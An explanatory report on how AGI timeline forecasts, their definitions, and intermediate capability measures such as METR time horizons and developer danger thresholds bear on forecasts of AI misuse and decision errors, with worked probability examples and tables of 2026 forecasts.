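# How AGI timelines and intermediate AI capabilities affect forecasts of misuse and decision error

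## What do AGI timelines have to do with misuse and bad decisions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as humans. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived, and forecasts of when it will, called timelines, differ by decades. Governments, companies and researchers rely on timelines, often without stating them, when they estimate how much people will misuse AI and how well people will make decisions with AI advice. Misuse means using AI to cause deliberate harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or working towards a biological weapon.

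AGI timelines affect forecasts of misuse and bad decisions through assumptions about AI capabilities. Someone who forecasts AI-assisted break-ins for 2029 has to assume what AI will be able to do that year and who will have access to it. Those assumptions depend largely on when the forecaster expects AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI ten years sooner will expect AI to be able to do more by 2029, and will usually predict more break-ins.

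### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

An AGI forecast is a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival in the next few years, more in the decades after, and usually some chance that AGI never comes. A headline such as "AGI by 2050" reduces this to a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster gives even odds that AGI will have arrived.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Combining these forecasts gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and moves the even-odds year to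 the later 2050s, but these estimates are rough because they multiply medians of separate answers.

For near-term misuse, the chance that AGI arrives early matters most, and a median alone doesn't show it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's personal timeline, gives a median of 2034 and a 25% chance by 2027. A security agency that prepared for nothing sooner than 2034 would be ignoring a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives by 2027. Two forecasters can share a median even if one puts 25% on the next three years and the other puts 2%.

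The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), has the same feature. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for the project AI Impacts. Respondents to the timing questions gave three pairs of year and probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the average curve reached 10% in 2027, four years after the survey, and 50% in 2047. An official responsible for vaccine stocks would treat a 10% chance as high, even though it is a weak basis for planning a career.

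### The definition moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to set aside work for which being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The median forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though the two look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

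Nobody has explained the 69-year gap, but Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem further away. Some respondents may have pictured physical work, or considered actual adoption despite the instruction not to. In a later round, answered in December 2024, both dates were earlier but most of the gap remained. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations.

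Forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the median forecast was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

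| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Early end of the curve | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 774 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
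| A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | One blogger (Astral Codex Ten) | 25% by 2027 | 2034 |

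Different definitions do not fully explain the differences between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a target that excluded physical work, which should be easier to reach than "every task", yet its median was later than that of the 2023 researchers. This may be partly because the target includes commercial sale and the question depended on whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Some of the difference must also come from the two groups holding different views.

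Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement over dates, but that much of it remains once everyone uses the same one. They list eight definitions, which range from AI that performs most economically valuable work to "transformative" AI whose effects rival the Industrial Revolution. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI was already here, under a definition in which AI only had to match a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

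Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion about AGI timelines by saying which stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Technical capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people build that ability into widely used products and workflows. The transformation of society begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different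 stages.

The time between stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Astral Codex Ten estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

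Misuse comes early on this scale because it doesn't depend on wide adoption. One attacker with access to a capable system may be enough. Misuse can start while a system is still inside the company, through an employee or a thief. More often it has to wait until outsiders can use or download the system, though that wait may be short. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Sarma and colleagues accordingly want security measures timed to capability, while policy on jobs and education can wait for measured economic effects.

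They also point out that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. A system can be hopeless at running a small business and still be very good at finding flaws in software, which is the ability that matters to someone forecasting cyberattacks.

People make mistakes on AI's advice once a system is deployed, because they have to consult it and trust it, and the number of these mistakes grows with use. Mistakes that come from a wrong forecast can happen at any stage of AI development. A school board could drop its language courses this year because it believes AI will make them pointless by 2030, whether or not such AI is ever built.

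### Uplift, misuse rates and conditional forecasts

Forecasts of harm rest on a few quantities that are easy to run together.

*Uplift* is how much access to AI improves a person's success at a task, compared with what they could do using other resources. By analogy, if a visitor finds an address on time in seven cases out of ten with a paper map and in nine with satellite navigation, the uplift is 20 percentage points. For a local taxi driver, the uplift from the same device is close to zero. Uplift therefore depends on who is using the system and what they had before, so a model's exam score does not measure it. The Singapore Consensus calls for "uplift studies" in biology and chemistry that measure how much a model actually adds to a would-be attacker's abilities.

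A *misuse rate* is the number of deliberate harmful uses, attempted or successful, in a stated population and period. Fifty card frauds a year is a high rate for a village bank but a low one for a bank with ten million customers, and the figure rises if it includes attempts that the bank blocked. For AI, the number of harmful uses is poorly known. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, find that AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. The Singapore Consensus describes misuse incidents as having "grown precipitously", but the number of people using AI has grown too, so the count of incidents alone cannot show whether the average user has become more dangerous.

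A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened. Someone can say "If it rains on Saturday, there is a 60% chance that they call off the match" without having a view on whether it will rain. The panel's date of 2050 is a conditional forecast, and so are the estimates that 272 experts gave to the research group MIT FutureTech, which GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises. On current trajectories, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Assuming reasonable, cost-effective countermeasures, they judged five to be that likely. The condition in that second set of estimates is a policy, but in forecasts of misuse it is more often a capability, such as whether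 AI can guide a novice through the difficult steps of an attack.

All this depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from realised harm. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it, access, any money, materials and skill the system does not supply, and defences that fail. The *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is only weak evidence of capability, because the tests did not show that the models could give such help, and it is no evidence that a novice has built a weapon. The Singapore Consensus reports a rise of over 1,000% in the vulnerabilities that new models have found in some critical software, but this does not show that harm has risen, since owners who find a flaw before attackers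 do can repair it.

### Errors with AI advice and errors about AI

A decision error is a worse choice than someone could have made with the evidence available. A bad outcome alone does not make a choice an error. Someone who gave a flood a 10% chance, took sensible precautions and was flooded anyway made no error.

Some bad decisions come from using AI as an adviser. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis from a system that is usually right, or overrule a correct one. People disagree about whether AI will improve decision-making. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 58.3% expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 36.9% expect this and 39% expect people to get worse at them.

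The other kind of bad decision comes from a wrong belief about AI itself, especially about what it will be able to do and when. Such a belief can lead people to act too early or too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

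The RAND study shows how an error about AGI timelines could lead to a bad decision. Language models wrote most of its prose, and Sarma and colleagues report that their checks found references to nonexistent papers, conflated concepts, and claims stated more confidently than in the sources. They corrected these errors, but the published summary still says that "full automation of labour" in the 2023 survey requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some ignored this instruction. It is unknown whether a model or a person introduced the error. A planner who relied on the summary could mistake the 69 years between the survey's two medians for a measured delay between invention and use, and conclude that society has most of a century to adapt, which the survey does not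 support.

### From a date to a forecast of harm

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% while AI lacks some ability and 5% once attackers can use it, and that the ability has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. A planner who treats the median as a date will forecast 1% for 2027 and 5% for 2034. Weighting each case by its probability gives 2% for 2027 (a quarter of 5% plus three quarters of 1%) and 3% for 2034. The planner's forecast is half what it should be for 2027 and much too high for 2034, even though both methods use the same attack rates.

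Suppose the planner took those percentages from an AGI timeline, but the ability attackers need will arrive sooner. If the chance that they have it by 2027 is 60%, the forecast for that year rises to 3.4%. Even a sound AGI timeline would be the wrong input, so a forecast of misuse needs a separate estimated date, with its own range of uncertainty, for each ability an attacker would use. The 5% could also change, since better defences would lower it and easier access to models might raise it.

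## What can AI systems do on the way to AGI?

A forecaster who wants a separate date for each ability an attacker would use needs a way to describe AI that falls short of AGI. Researchers have proposed several methods. Some grade systems against people, some measure the length of the tasks a system can finish, and others estimate how much of its research an AI company could hand over to AI. The results can look very different for the same system because AI capability is uneven. A model may beat most professionals at one task and fail at another that people find easier.

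### Grading systems against people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, grades AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. An "Emerging" system is roughly at the level of an unskilled person, a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, graded as either narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to earn that grade. By that standard, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, rates the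 systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI".

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately because it depends on how people use a system. A company can run an Expert-level model as a tool that waits for instructions, while someone else lets the same model act alone. This distinction is useful for thinking about misuse, since an attacker may give a model more autonomy than its developer would.

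The overall grade is less useful. A model at the 99th percentile for finding software flaws and the 30th for everything else would count as Emerging AGI, and so would a model without that skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two grades of generality are too few. They propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests. Those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being graded.

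*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests designed for people and combined the results into a percentage. Sarma and colleagues give the scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with a serious weakness in long-term memory.

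Each domain counts for a tenth of the total, so a system that could form no lasting memories might still score 90%, though it would do poorly in any job that depends on remembering what a client said last month. The tests also leave out some abilities that matter at work, such as carrying a project through over several weeks. For both reasons, a score of 57% doesn't mean that a system is a little over halfway to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, proposes another list of cognitive abilities, because existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack good comparisons with human performance.

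### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times people with relevant expertise as they work through a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Models tend to succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail at tasks that take days, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

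P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half. METR repeats the fit for each model and plots the horizons against release dates to show how quickly the horizons double.

*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a co-author of the original paper, discusses one such result. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks were for people, not how long the model worked, and the model may have finished much sooner.

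### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, compared with even odds at 50%, and the model can reach those odds only on shorter tasks. In the formula, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/b).

If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of an hour and a quarter. If *b* is 0.6, the curve is flatter and the same model's 80% horizon is only half an hour. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much further. Even with *b* at 1, the model's 99% horizon is about three minutes.

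This probably explains why descriptions of AI in early 2026 seem to conflict. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 dates from about the same time, but it is for tasks that the model fails half the time.

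How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on its use. A fraudster who can try the same trick on a thousand people may profit from a system that usually fails, while a pharmacist who uses AI to check doses needs one that almost never fails.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. That spring, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, a few very long ones can change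 the estimate a lot, and the rest depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

The choice of tasks had already changed the results once. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

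In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come third-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information. The lengths of the added tasks are also estimates of how long people would need, so they are less certain than measured times.

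Longer tasks do not solve another problem with the measure, which is that the kinds of tasks that make convenient tests also suit AI training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up in 2024 but cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. People still share METR's chart of software tasks as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a practice that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes.

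METR's November update also covered tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Stages in automating AI research

Forecasters pay close attention to software tasks because AI that could take over AI research might speed up all later progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three milestones to track progress toward such AI.

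The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers working without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it more simply as AI that can fully automate AI research and development. The last milestone is "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which at least matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. An Automated Coder might know nothing useful about growing a virus, but TED-AI would know as much as a leading virologist.

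Lifland and colleagues first used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but they now see large weaknesses in that method. They don't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A model might complete year-long programming tasks and still need engineers to decide which programs to write.

They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026 are a twofold speed-up for current AI and a twentyfold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The evidence for the twofold figure is poor. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, which Lifland and colleagues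 suspect is too high.

Nobody has observed a company making the choice in the definition, but OpenAI has asked its researchers something similar. *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. That is a large share, but well short of every engineer, and people do not always do what they say in surveys.

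AI can affect research before any of these milestones is reached. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's pace of progress roughly doubled and attributes most of the increase to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What systems could do in late 2026

The most striking results come from mathematics. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of a corrected set by September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

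ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar interactive tasks, all of which people can solve. The best score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives Astra two scores from the same day in September: 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with software features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. The difference matters for forecasts of misuse because an attacker who builds good tools around a model can get much more out of it than its standard score indicates.

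| Kind of work | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% (QbitAI) | September 2026 |
| Unfamiliar interactive tasks (ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up) | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%; people solve all of them (ARC Prize Foundation) | September 2026 |
| Real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person 2–4 hours | Agents finish an estimated 46% on their own (OpenAI) | October 2026 |
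| Real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person 4–8 hours | Agents finish an estimated 35% on their own (OpenAI) | October 2026 |
| Designing new tests of AI | METR's researchers found no model's design useful (Newsroom America) | November 2026 |

The research tasks in the table come from everyday work inside OpenAI, where instructions can be vague and tools can break. Agents improved quickly. In March they finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human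 intervention.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

OpenAI's own figures make Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon believable. Success falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks double in length. Extending that shallow curve to shorter tasks puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours and the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. This is a crude calculation from two points, and Naam reached his figure differently, by adjusting OpenAI's data upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

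The size of the gap is less certain. Naam compares the company data with METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not with horizons that METR measured for the same systems. METR's task lengths also reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even with a factor of ten, a gap of three or four times would remain. So a week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can do a week of a researcher's actual job. The benchmark may be a better guide to tasks with a clear goal and a quick test of success, such as crashing a piece of software.

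### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI developers tighten security before AGI. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

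Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers giving people with only basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

A model can cross one of these thresholds while falling well short of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was still far below human scores, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated the much weaker GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

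Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company appears to have crossed it already. This is her interpretation of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, not a finding by the company.

Capability thresholds depend on judgement, and a model just below one may still be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) finds that AI has outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, but test scores alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they do not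 measure how much it would help an attacker.

### Is AGI a coherent threshold?

Some AI researchers think uneven capability makes it pointless to ask when AGI will arrive. As Sarma and colleagues present the objection, a system might write code like an expert but fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. If AI stays this uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine results from different domains into one.

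Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI remains well defined if it means performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert. Under this definition, a system that fails at one task is not AGI, however well it does the others, so nobody has to decide how much each task counts.

The reply works for that definition, but it doesn't cover the one Sarma and colleagues mainly use, which requires AI to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. What counts as "most" depends on how people divide work into tasks and how much weight they give each one, so two people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

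Even the strict definition is little help in judging how close a system is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI that beats people in 80% of domains could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain. Suppose a system can do 80 of the 100 tasks in an office. It could run the rest of the office if the other 20 tasks all belong to one department, but it couldn't fully replace anyone if every job includes at least one of them.

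An attacker may not need the missing 20 tasks, or may be able to do them personally. AI would reach "all tasks at expert level" only after mastering the tasks that are hardest for it, so this threshold is a coherent target for a timeline but a poor warning of misuse.

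## When do forecasters expect AGI-like systems, and why do they disagree?

As of late 2026, published forecasts of AGI or something close to it range from 2027 to the end of the century. Part of that range exists because forecasters define AGI differently. They also disagree about whether the recent pace of progress will last, whether AI can speed up its own development, and how long people will take to start using new AI abilities in ordinary work.

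The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

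Larger groups give later dates. Their medians range from 2042 to 2098 across the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers answer precisely worded forecasting questions, fall between these dates and the earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

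| Who, and when | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
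| Metaculus crowd, about 2025 (Sarma and colleagues) | AI meets the site's criteria for "weak" or "strong" AGI, some of which involve robotics | Around 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2098 |
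| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The first row describes an event inside one company, while the last requires a product on sale that can do any desk job. That difference could explain several years of the gap, but it can hardly explain all 23, because people who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 usually expect the remaining abilities to follow quickly.

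Some of the forecasts also rest on older information. The survey's respondents answered before any of the systems that set the records of 2026 existed, and the expert panel answered months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates. Newer information probably won't make all forecasters agree, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

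### Surveys and crowds

An AGI date from a survey summarises many private judgements, which can draw on knowledge that no chart contains, such as a researcher's sense of which problems her field keeps failing to solve. But respondents don't have to show their reasoning, and many have probably never thought hard about the year 2060.

Forecasts can change a lot in a short time. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI could perform every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for when it could automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. AI improved a great deal in that year, but a 48-year shift shows that respondents did not have a firm view of when every occupation could be automated.

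Crowd forecasts react faster. On Metaculus, each forecaster gives a probability distribution for the date on which AI will meet published criteria and can change it at any time. The site combines these into one forecast and scores forecasters once the answer is known. Scoring soon shows who is good at predicting next month's inflation figures, but it comes too late to help with AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can also see the current crowd forecast and may move towards it, so their forecasts are not all independent.

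Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from this because the direction does not depend on one method. But the people behind all three follow the same product launches and read the same commentary, so they could all be overreacting.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Trend extrapolation starts from a measurement and assumes that its growth will continue. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the usual choice. The calculation is:

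time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. They could start from METR's spring 2026 estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is 10.4 times longer, or about 3.4 doublings.

The date then depends on the doubling time. METR's January figures are 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay (Favaro and Clark, 2026), puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

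| Doubling time | Time to a month-long horizon | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | Early 2027 |
| 4 months | About 13.5 months | Around mid-2027 |
| 196 days | About 22 months | Early 2028 |

The starting value is uncertain because METR's estimate of 16 hours was only a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every projected date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is three months in the fastest case and six and a half months in the slowest. Recent models manage about a working week on METR's longer tasks from November, which also suggests a higher starting value. If the starting value is 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is only two doublings away.

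The example, however, requires success only half the time. Horizons at 80% success have been roughly five times shorter, so reaching the same horizon at that rate takes about 2.3 more doublings. This lengthens the three waits to about 17, 23 and 37 months. Someone who needs the month's work done reliably could therefore be waiting until 2029, based on the same data and formula.

A system with a month-long time horizon wouldn't be AGI. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to reading METR's original trend as a prediction of AGI within five years. It argued that the study showed little about AGI, except that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend still shouldn't be read as a prediction of AGI, but it has since become steeper, which makes it weaker evidence against those forecasts.

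*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and says this suggests a median forecast of AGI in three years. It also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small part of their computing budgets. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

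### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project simulates AI progress instead of extrapolating a single trend. Its model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with software improvements that get more out of the same computing power. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the model simulates when companies will reach that amount. In the simulation, better AI also does more of the research, which brings the next improvement sooner.

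In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the requirement from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Each of the three forecasters then chose how much weight to give each method.

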